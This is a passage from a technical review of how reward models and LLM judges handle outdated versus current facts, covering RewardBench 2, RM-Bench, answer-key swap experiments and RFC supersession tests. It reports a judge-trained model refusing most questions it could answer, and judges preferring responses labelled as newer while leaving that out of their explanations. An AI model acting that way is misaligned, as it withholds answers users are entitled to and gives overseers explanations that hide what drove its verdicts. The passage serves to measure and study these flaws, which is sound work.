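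The researchers also compared natural errors with induced ones. Reward models did worst when all three inaccurate responses contained natural errors. Using only such items would have left too few, so the subset mixes 213 natural cases with 269 induced ones. These add up to 482, but the paper gives 475 elsewhere. The ranking of reward models was similar whichever mixture the researchers used, with correlations above 0.85. A chatbot that names a former coach because its training data is old has made a natural error. If outdated answers are as hard to detect as other natural errors, scores on the mixed subset overstate how well reward models would handle them.

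More recent scores vary widely. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the part of the subset they had not used to develop their method. RRM-32B, a generative reward model, scored 55.4%, and two smaller ones, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and RRM-7B, scored 39.8% and 36.0%. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the facts. A prompted judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 69.1% to 84.4% when Yue and colleagues gave it general written guidance on evaluating responses in this domain. Its weights stayed the same, so most of the gain presumably came from better use of knowledge it already had.

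The labels are less reliable than agreement between two models suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the accurate response in every item that passed the filter, but it scored only 73.3% when the researchers later tested it as a judge on the same sets of four responses. Differences in the prompt, the order of the responses or ties between ratings could explain why its verdicts changed.

### Labels or base model

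*RewardBench 2* also reports results for reward models that the researchers trained themselves, varying the base model and the preference data separately. The table gives factuality scores for three base models of similar size. Each score is for the reward model trained from that base that did best on the whole benchmark.

| Base model | Tulu preference data | Skywork preference data | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
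| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |

Training the same base model on the Tulu data instead of the Skywork data raised its score by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Switching among these base models while keeping the data source the same changed the score by at most 6.3 points. When trained on both sources of data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 81.3%, seven points above the 8-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that the preference data can matter at least as much as the base model for telling correct responses from incorrect ones. This is consistent with the earlier finding that base models leave lasting differences in values, because the base models here also still differed after identical training.

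GPT-4o supplied the 270,000 preferences in the Tulu data and also labelled the factuality subset, so some of the advantage may come from learning to match GPT-4o's judgments, including the wrong ones. If GPT-4o labelled a former coach as the current one, a reward model trained on its preferences could learn the same mistake, and the benchmark would count it as correct.

### When a labeller takes a new fact for an error

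The paper does not describe a search step in the labelling, so GPT-4o and Claude apparently had to rely on what they learned in training. If a fact changed recently, this could reverse the label or remove the item.

Suppose someone asked in late 2024 which game had most recently won the Spiel des Jahres. The correct answer was Sky Team, which won that July, and the previous winner was Dorfromantik. If GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023, the cutoff that one version gave for itself, it would probably label "Dorfromantik" accurate and "Sky Team" inaccurate. The outcome would then depend on Claude:

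- If Claude also lacked the 2024 result, it would pick Dorfromantik. The item would stay in the benchmark with its label reversed, and a reward model that knew about Sky Team would lose a point for it.
- If Claude knew the result, it would pick Sky Team. The two labellers would disagree, and the researchers would discard the item.

Under this procedure, an item keeps the right label only if both labellers knew about the change. The filter removes items where only one of them knew, and these often involve the recent changes that matter most in a test for outdated answers. This is an inference from the method, and the paper gives no count of such items.

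Language models without search do give outdated answers when they answer questions themselves. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested them on laws that legislators had amended after the models' training cutoffs. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome about 40% of the time, even though many questions had only two possible outcomes. None of its legal reasoning was correct. The models seldom declined to answer, and in most cases they confidently applied the superseded provision.

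A labeller has an easier job than a model that must produce the answer, because the current answer may be among the responses it reads. *ViAdminShift* mentions earlier work in which language models often chose the current answer in a multiple-choice question but wrote an outdated one when answering freely. But seeing the current answer can help only if the labeller knows something about the change, so it wouldn't help GPT-4o with an award that its training data didn't cover.

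A few wrong rejections can also do a lot of damage in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied language models trained with an LLM judge as the reward. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. It still knew the capitals, since it answered 94% of the questions correctly once the researchers blocked the response "I don't know". Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. By contrast, when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer, but the mistake did not spread to other questions.

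The experiment did not test outdated knowledge, because the capitals of former states don't change. But a judge with old data would also tend to reject correct answers in clusters, such as the names of recently appointed coaches. If the same pattern held, a chatbot trained on its verdicts would repeat some outdated names and refuse to answer many other questions about current coaches. Comparing only the outdated and current names would miss the refusals. Also scoring "I don't know" would show whether the reward model prefers it to the current name.

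### From benchmark scores to chatbot results

A developer who chooses a reward model by its factuality score needs to know whether the score predicts better responses. *RewardBench 2* examined whether it does in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

In the best-of-n test, a small chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and the average quality of its selections was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality had the strongest correlation. However, benchmark scores correlated less with results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the closest of the seven sets to questions such as who coaches a club. The researchers point out that PopQA results also correlated less with results on the other test sets.

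The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same chatbot with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. It scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Chatbot's average after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nine from the chatbot's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same family, kept as deliberately poor controls | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
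| Two from the same family, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark could be used to identify the poor reward models, but among the nine good ones, a higher score did not lead to a visibly better chatbot. The best chatbot was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-n selection, yet training with them barely improved the chatbot. The researchers found a similar gap between scores and training results with other benchmarks, including RM-Bench.

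They advise training a chatbot with a reward model from the same model family. That may work poorly for facts that change. A reward model built on the chatbot's base model probably has the same knowledge cutoff, so it can't correct the chatbot on facts the chatbot lacks. A newer reward model from another family might have been trained on those facts but be less effective in training the chatbot. None of the nine tasks tested changed facts separately, so this conflict remains a prediction.

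Reward models also slightly preferred responses written by their own base model or its close relatives when ranking responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. This is another reason not to take the outdated and current responses from different chatbots.

### RM-Bench and the pull of style

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style. Its questions cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each starts with a correct and an incorrect response, both detailed and formatted with features such as headings and lists. A language model rewrites each response in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

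| Correct response | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the incorrect response has it in the hard ones, and the styles match in the normal ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B and found an accuracy of 87.6% on the easy comparisons, 70.6% on the normal ones and 42.4% on the hard ones. The correct and incorrect answers were the same throughout, so the differences in accuracy came from style alone.

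A test for outdated answers could accidentally produce a swing like this if its paired responses aren't matched on features such as length. Pairs with a longer current response would resemble RM-Bench's easy comparisons, and pairs with a longer outdated response would resemble its hard ones.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by estimating how much each training pair contributed to it, reweighting the pairs and retraining the reward model. The version that helped most on the hard comparisons raised accuracy on them to 56.6%, but lowered accuracy on the easy ones to 73.6%. Accuracy on the normal comparisons barely changed, falling from 70.6% to 69.1%. The reward model relied less on style but did not become better at recognising the correct answer. Similarly, a method that removes a preference for length probably won't stop a reward model from preferring outdated answers.

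The incorrect responses to RM-Bench's chat questions contain factual errors that the benchmark's creators inserted. Yue and colleagues count only 129 different questions in this group, so even if every inserted error were an outdated answer, the questions would support only a rough estimate of how often reward models prefer outdated answers. The errors are also induced, and reward models detected induced errors more easily in *RewardBench 2*.

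Neither benchmark provides a separate score for errors that were once true. The *RewardBench 2* paper describes no step that identifies them, and the published accounts of RM-Bench by Wang and colleagues and in *Skywork-Reward-V2* mention no such category. The benchmarks may still contain some. To find them, someone would have to check whether each false claim in the incorrect responses was once true. The natural errors in RewardBench 2 would be the best place to start, because language models with old training data may have written some of them.

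Other common reward model benchmarks have the same gap. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes several, including PPE, with 16,038 human preference pairs, and JudgeBench, with 620 response pairs that emphasise factual and logical correctness. None of its descriptions mentions facts that change. The human preferences in PPE are votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and these votes can become outdated like any other preference label.

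*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) criticises this reliance on fixed, pre-labelled data. Its method instead searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the responses on which two reward models disagree most. If one reward model had an older base model than the other, some disagreements might involve facts that had changed in between. A person would still have to check which answer was current.

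### Common words and established names

Very short responses can remove most differences in style from an experiment. In the capital-of-Italy test from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the score dropped when "Rome" continued with "also known as The Eternal City", then partly recovered once the nickname proved correct. Adding a true explanation after a current answer could therefore lower the response's score. The test covers one reward model and a fact that has not changed in living memory.

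Christian and colleagues used even shorter responses, of a single token each. They tested every token in each reward model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. More frequent words tended to score higher in most of the ten models. When they controlled for how positive or negative the words were, most of the significant effects of word frequency disappeared for "the best thing ever", but not for "the worst thing ever".

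The likely reason is that positive words are more common in English than negative ones. A reward model that rightly gives "love" a high score as the best thing ever will also appear to favour common words. Suitable answers for the worst thing ever are negative and therefore rarer, which can hide a preference for common words until the regression accounts for sentiment. The results for "worst" are therefore the strongest evidence that word frequency itself matters, and the results for "best" are the weakest. Several of the ten models share a developer or a base model, so they don't provide ten independent confirmations.

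Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the base model, which learned during pretraining to give common words a higher probability. Their comparison of the ten models modestly supports this. Reward models with the same base model ranked the tokens more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for RewardBench leaderboard position, but leaderboard position explained much more of the similarity.

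Reward models seem to score common words higher, but no experiment has tested whether they also favor long-established names. If they do, a former coach with years of press coverage would start with an advantage even in a reward model that had learned of the change. The effect may not extend to names, because a name usually consists of several tokens and a factual question has a right answer, which may outweigh familiarity. Familiarity could also favor the current answer. Luis Enrique had coached Barcelona and Spain before he moved to Paris, so his name was already common in football reports when he took the job.

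## Experiments on language models used as judges

An LLM judge can explain its verdict, and a researcher can give it an answer key or a dated document and see whether the verdict changes. A scalar reward model gives only a score, which reveals much less. None of the experiments described here asked a judge to choose between a current and an outdated answer from memory alone. The closest ones gave judges an answer key that contradicted what they had learned, or asked them whether a cited document was still in force on a given date.

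### Judges with a wrong answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow the reference answer they are given. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to mark the response correct if it agreed with the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, for example changing what Iceland is made of from "volcanoes" to "glaciers". A response that says "glaciers" should then be marked correct, and a judge that rejects it is relying on its parametric knowledge instead of the reference.

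The same kind of conflict arises when the answer key reflects a change more recent than the judge's training data. If the key names Luis Enrique as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain but the judge was trained on data that names Thomas Tuchel, it may mark "Luis Enrique" wrong.

For each question, Lee and colleagues prepared an original and a swapped reference, and a response to match each. Every reference went with every response, which gave four cases to grade, two correct and two incorrect. Their main measure is

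accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference.

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of zero. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (web searches), PopQA (short factual questions) and SciQ (school science). They also graded about 450 questions from the August 2025 release of FreshQA, excluding its false-premise questions.

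A random swap replaced the reference with another answer of the same broad type from the same dataset. For instance, Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football, replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap used a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to fit the question, such as another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges judged it to be the right answer, so these swaps resemble answers that were never true. The researchers designed neither method to use formerly correct answers, which would be plausible and might also match what an old judge had learned.

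Random swaps on FreshQA lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 97.1% to 64.3%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.1%. The table shows seven of the judges, and its last two columns separate the errors they made with the swapped key.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Rejects the response that matches the swapped key | Accepts the response that matches the original key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
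| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 46.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 42.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 67.4% | 41.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.4% | 77.2% | 21.3% | 24.4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 49.2% | 11.3% |

A judge reverses the ranking of the two responses only if, on the same question, it rejects the one that matches the answer key and accepts the one that contradicts it. The smaller of the two error rates is therefore an upper limit on how often that happened. The limit is 6.0% for GPT-4o, which rejected both responses on at least 59% of the questions, one because it contradicted GPT-4o's knowledge and the other because it contradicted the key. Qwen-2.5-72B made fewer errors overall but could have reversed the ranking on up to 21% of questions.

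If an old judge did the same with a current answer key, it would often produce a tie instead of preferring the outdated answer. That could still harm training, because the chatbot would earn no reward for the current answer. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a dozen wrong rejections were enough to make a model refuse most questions of one kind.

The gaps were much smaller with plausible swaps. GPT-4o's gap on FreshQA fell from 32.8 points to 8.4, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 26.2 to 1.4. Lee and colleagues suggest that an absurd reference answer conflicts more strongly with the judge's stored knowledge than a plausible one. A newly appointed coach is a plausible answer, so the smaller gaps better indicate how a judge would treat a reference answer that names one.

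Models trained to reason before answering were consistently better. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 28.4 points on FreshQA with random swaps, while the reasoning version lost 3.8. For the ordinary and reasoning versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, the losses were 23.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

Prompting helped less reliably. The researchers tried several prompts with GPT-4o, and the table gives its accuracy gap on FreshQA in points.

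| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote over several rounds of reasoning | 39.6 | 1.9 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o worse with random swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict wrong, and in all 50 GPT-4o's written reasoning used outside knowledge instead of the key. In one, the key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o wrote that the correct answer should be Shere Khan. With plausible swaps, reasoning removed about three-quarters of the gap. This is encouraging for recently changed facts, although GPT-4o was given the right answer in the key, and a reward model usually isn't.

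### When judges defer to the key

Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges' own knowledge caused the errors. They had each judge answer the questions itself, kept the questions on which its answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open. They conclude that judges can grade reliably when the reference agrees with what the judges know.

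The same result also limits that explanation. In this test, the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, yet the judge graded about as accurately with either one as the reference. A contradiction alone is therefore not enough to make a judge disregard the reference. Judges may have known little about the questions they got wrong, or may have recognised the right answer once they saw it.

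The FreshQA figures support this. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original reference on 200 of 452 questions. With the original reference as the key, it accepted the matching response about 97% of the time, so it rejected about 15 in all. Even if all 15 were among the 200 questions, it accepted at least

(200 − 15) / 200 ≈ 92%

of the responses that contradicted its own answer but matched the key. Some of those 200 answers were probably outdated, since the FreshQA release came a year after this version of GPT-4o. Others may simply have been wrong. So a judge with old knowledge can often grade current answers correctly if someone supplies a current key.

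Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap for fast-changing questions than for facts that never change, even though an old judge's knowledge is most often wrong on fast-changing questions. They suggest that judges have weaker knowledge of facts that change often, and so defer to the key more readily.

The researchers' explanation for the smaller gap is more likely than the alternative that even the original reference for a fast-changing question may contradict the judge's knowledge, although they did not measure how confident the judges were. Such contradictions would lower accuracy with the original key and shrink the gap, but they can't explain much of the difference. GPT-4o made errors in only 2.9% of cases with the original FreshQA keys, and about a third of the questions were fast-changing. Even if every error had fallen on those questions, its accuracy on them would still have been about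 91%, so this effect could reduce the gap by at most nine points.

If this is right, the hardest facts for a judge may be those that stayed the same for decades and then changed, such as the name of a long-serving head of state. A judge would have learned the old answer firmly and might grade by it even when the reference answer gives the new one. A prize that goes to a new winner every July should cause fewer of these errors. The swapped-in answers were wrong entities rather than former answers, so this prediction needs a separate test.

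Every judge had a larger gap when the swapped reference named one of the people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views than when it named one of the least viewed. For example, one swapped reference named Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. A judge has enough information about him to reject that answer, but may have none that rules out an obscure name. This is another reason to choose a never-true answer from the same field as the outdated one.

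*Task Matters* (2025) found a similar tendency in GPT-4o by examining cases where the model disagreed with human graders. The paper warns that more capable models may be worse, but it bases this on GPT-5.2's performance under conflict in its wider experiments, not on that model's grading. GPT-5 was one of the least affected judges in Lee and colleagues' tests.

### Judging whether a document is still in force

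*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* comes closer to outdated answers because its wrong answers really were correct once. It uses Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that describe how the internet works. Their publisher keeps an index of which document replaced which, and when. The researchers drew 48 replacements from this index and wrote questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies...?" Each replacement gave them four answers to judge:

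- An outdated answer cites the old document after its replacement.
- A current answer cites the new document on the same date.
- A date control cites the old document on a date before the new one existed, so the answer is correct.
- A decoy cites an old document that a newer one updates but does not replace, so the answer is also correct.

For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011, a month after the older document appeared. Both are titled "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment". An answer that cites RFC 6312 would have been right in July 2011 but is wrong for October 2026.

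The judges received the title, date and abstract of both documents, without any sentence announcing that one had replaced the other. An outdated answer counted as caught only if the judge's output stated that a later document had replaced the cited one. The table gives the results out of 48 when the judges had only the texts.

| Judge | Outdated answers caught | Date controls wrongly flagged | Decoys wrongly flagged |
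|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 6 |

These judges took the date into account, but in an earlier pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B objected to old documents whatever the date. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated answers, more than Claude did in the main test, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so it got both versions right for at most 5 of the 48 replacements. The controls are necessary to detect this behavior. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms on the controls from 43 to 5.

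The judges also wrongly flagged some decoys that had almost the same title as the newer document beside them, but none of the 15 decoys with different titles. Of the 33 with near-identical titles, GPT-5.5 flagged 8, Gemini 6, Claude 9 and Gemma 6. The judges were more likely to miss real replacements when the title had changed. Of 15 such cases, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2.

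The judges may therefore have treated similarity between two documents as a sign that one replaced the other. Similarity is often a good clue with RFCs, because a replacement usually repeats much of the old abstract. The decoys did not match the real replacements in similarity, so the test can't show whether the judges relied on the titles or the abstracts. Some false alarms are also defensible. For example, RFC 8210 describes a newer version of a protocol without formally replacing RFC 6810, and a reader might well prefer the newer document.

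The names of two football coaches offer no such clue, so these catch rates probably overstate how well the judges would recognise an outdated coach. The pilot also included a harder version, in which judges saw the answer and its citation but neither text. The score was the share of outdated answers caught minus the share of date controls wrongly flagged. Gemini's score fell from 92 points with both texts to 46 without them, Claude's from 71 to 21, Gemma's from 67 to 12, and Qwen 2.5 32B's from −2 to −38. These figures come from only 24 replacements (48 for Qwen), but the harder version is closer to the task of a reward model that has no source to read.

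### A record with missing replacements

Developers often give a judge a record of which documents are still valid. To test how judges use such a record, the researchers added a line to the prompt stating the cited document's status. When the record was correct, every judge caught all 48 outdated answers except Gemma, which caught 47. False alarms on decoys fell to 4 for Claude and to none for the others. A simple program that looks up the record would also catch all 48 outdated answers.

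The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The judges could still read both texts. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated answers the judges caught under different versions of the prompt.

| Judge | Texts only | Record lists "in force" | Record lists "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
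|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A single line in the prompt reduced the number of outdated answers Gemini caught from 23 to 1. In all 23 of its misses, Gemini didn't object to the answer at all. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it didn't restore any judge to its earlier level.

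The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but their false alarms on decoys also returned to about the level seen with the texts alone. The record was correct about the decoys, so a judge that weighed it against the texts in each case should have avoided these false alarms. The three judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

The reply form offered a fixed list of reasons, so a judge might detect the conflict but have no way to report it. The researchers therefore added a reason for a record that conflicts with the evidence. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated answers, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The original lack of this option explains many of the cases where Gemini passed an outdated answer without reporting the conflict, but few of the other judges' cases.

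This reliance on the record seems inconsistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that judges ignore a wrong answer key. The results probably differ because the judges had learned some of the facts more firmly than others. A key stating that Iceland is made of glaciers contradicts something they learned firmly, but few judges will have learned firmly which RFC replaced RFC 6312. If so, an out-of-date key would do the most damage on obscure or fast-changing facts, where judges are least likely to reject it.

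The sample is small. A second random choice of missing replacements gave similar results (Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0), but 12 of its 24 cases also appeared in the first. Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts in the pilot but lost 8 of 17 in the main test. This difference arose mostly because different replacements were missing. The drop appears reliable for these four judges, but the differences between judges are not reliable. All the documents come from one series, the judges read abstracts instead of full texts, and the hosted models answered each prompt only once.

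### Judges that prefer whatever looks newer

A judge can also err in the opposite direction, by favouring a response because it is labelled as recent. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points towards the response labelled new, and Gemini's by 4. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested strongly preferred responses labelled 2025. The judges rarely mentioned the date when explaining their choices, so their explanations would not have revealed the preference.

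Something similar happens when models answer questions about the law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued around the introduction of the country's Civil Code. Nine language models had to decide whether the old or the new law applied to each case. They were right in over 70% of the new-law cases but in fewer than 25% of the old-law ones. Hints about how to choose between the two laws helped considerably, so the models apparently had more relevant knowledge than they used.

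Only the old-law cases exposed this bias, and a date control exposes it in pairs of current and outdated answers. The control would also identify a judge that had no information about the change and chose the correct answer from labels such as "as of October 2026" and "as of 2023".

### Stability and sensitivity

A good judge should ignore changes that don't matter and respond to those that do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two separately:

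stability S = the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same,

sensitivity R = the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

Stability and sensitivity are informative only when read together. A judge that gives every response the same verdict has perfect stability and no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has the opposite result.

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Relevant edits widened the claim, for example by changing "some" to "all", or made it more certain, such as by removing "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, word order or level of formality. Three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. The researchers then removed pairs where the labellers disagreed or the edit had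 not worked as intended, which left 342.

The seven judges graded each sentence, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff to keep its stability at 0.90 or above. At those cutoffs, stability averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319, meaning the judges changed their verdicts after only about a third of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive (0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the least (0.093). On average, judges changed their verdicts more often when "some" became "all" (0.445) than when a hedge was removed (0.210).

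When asked to grade the same sentence again, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same grade only 41% of the time, so some of the measured sensitivity to the edit may be noise.

The edits left facts, numbers and names unchanged by design, so the figure of 0.319 can't be used to predict how judges respond to a changed date. The two measures still apply to date changes. In the Spiel des Jahres example, moving the evaluation date from 1 March to 1 May 2026 is an irrelevant edit, because Bomb Busters was the latest winner on both days. Moving it from 1 March to 7 October is relevant, because JinxO won in July. A reward model that changes its preference in both cases is reacting to any new date rather than to a change in the latest winner.

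Sensitivity counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. A reward model that preferred JinxO in March and Bomb Busters in October would count as sensitive, even though both answers were wrong. The reversal rate excludes such cases, so a tester should report it alongside stability.

The RFC results give a rough estimate of how sensitive the judges are to dates. With both texts available, GPT-5.5 changed its finding about the old document between the two dates for 46 of 48 replacements (96%), Gemini did so for 43 (90%), and Qwen 2.5 32B did so for at most 11 (23%). The best judges were far more sensitive to dates than the judges in Chen and colleagues' study were to overstated claims. But the RFC prompts included each document's publication date, so a judge could pass the date controls just by detecting that the newer document did not yet exist.

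Chen and colleagues also tested whether simple programs could predict a benchmark's preferred response from features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. Their best program picked the preferred response in 62.4% of pairs from RewardBench 2 and 54.7% from RM-Bench, compared with 50% for random guessing. A tester could run such a program on pairs of current and outdated answers, after replacing the names with a blank. If it still picked the current response much more than half the time, the remaining wording would reveal which answer was current.

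### Applying the results to scalar reward models

If a judge's parametric knowledge can override an answer key, the knowledge that a scalar reward model inherits from its base model should affect its scores at least as much when there is no key. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a scalar reward model.

The effect of adding a key or a record is harder to predict. An LLM judge has been trained to follow instructions, while a scalar reward model learned only to predict which response people or AI systems preferred, so a warning that a record is incomplete might not affect the reward model's scores. A tester could check by scoring JinxO and Bomb Busters with no record, with a full list of winners, and with a list that ends in 2025. If the short list pushed the margin further towards Bomb Busters, the reward model would be following the record as Gemini did.

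Reasoning before giving a verdict helped Qwen-3-30B a lot, but a model that outputs only a number can't do this. The results for ordinary judges may therefore be a better guide to scalar reward models. Generative reward models that write out their reasoning could do better, particularly if their prompt includes an up-to-date answer key.

Scores also don't show the reason for an objection. With both texts available, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 current answers in the RFC study and Claude to 19, but neither model's response mentioned that a later document had replaced the one cited. The researchers suspect that many of these objections arose because the question used the old document's title. A scalar reward model might lower its score for the same reason, and a tester would see only the lower score. If this penalty affected only the current answer, it would also lower the reward margin.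 The date control helps distinguish such a penalty from an effect of the reward model's knowledge of the change, because the penalty should appear on both dates, while the effect of knowledge should depend on the date.

A scalar reward model rarely gives two responses the same score. Where GPT-4o rejected both the answer in the key and the answer it knew, a scalar reward model would still rank one above the other. The low upper limit on how often GPT-4o reversed the ranking is therefore weak evidence of how often a scalar reward model would prefer an outdated answer. To measure stability and sensitivity, a tester can use the sign of the reward margin as the verdict. Chen and colleagues' method of applying one cutoff to all of a judge's grades would not work, because a reward model's scores for different questions have no common zero point.

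## Old and new facts in the language models that reward models are built from

A scalar reward model usually starts from a language model's weights, so it begins training on preference pairs with whatever that model had learned about Thomas Tuchel and Luis Enrique. This knowledge can influence the scores but doesn't determine them, because the language model learned which words tend to follow a question, and preference training then teaches the reward model which responses people or AI systems prefer.

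Christian and colleagues traced one inherited preference to the underlying language models. Their Llama reward models had favoured words about achievement, while their Gemma reward models had favoured words about attachment. They then measured the probability that the underlying language models gave to 82 such nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama 3.2 3B ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked the attachment words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The pattern appeared even in the versions that had only been pretrained.

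A reward model could inherit a preference for an old fact from its base model in the same way. But these prompts had no right answer. When a question does have one, preference labels may favor the correct name, so a reward model may inherit fewer of its base model's preferences about facts than about values.

### Newer facts that a model holds but ranks second

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* distinguishes newer facts that a language model lacks from newer facts that it has but ranks below the older ones. The paper calls the second case "parametric temporal conflict" (PTC).

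The researchers gave four language models, none of them trained to follow instructions, a plain question and a dated question about each of 8,746 changes of office-holder. They did not let the models write answers. Instead, they scored each of the two names a for a question x by its average log probability per token:

s(a, x) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i of a | x and the earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens in the name. Dividing by n stops a long name from losing just because it has more tokens. A change counts as a conflict if the older name scores higher with the plain question and the newer name scores higher with the dated one. For the main results, the newer name also had to score at least −3 with the dated question, which means an average probability of about 5% per token (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The researchers treat the newer fact as missing when its score falls below that threshold.

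| Model | Older name leads, plain question (OPR) | Changes that pass the filter | Conflicts among those (filtered PTC) | Date switches the lead to the newer name (raw PTC) | Date switches the lead to the older name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
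| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

OPR, the paper's own outdated-preference rate, covers all 8,746 changes and compares probabilities, not reward scores. Filtered PTC covers only the changes that pass the filter, and the last two columns cover all 8,746.

The paper does not report the last column, but it can be calculated from the other figures. With the plain question, Llama favoured the newer name in 46.0% of changes. Adding the date switched another 7.3% to the newer name, but Llama favoured the newer name in only 50.5% of changes with the dated question. The date must therefore have switched 46.0 + 7.3 − 50.5 = 2.8% of changes away from the newer name.

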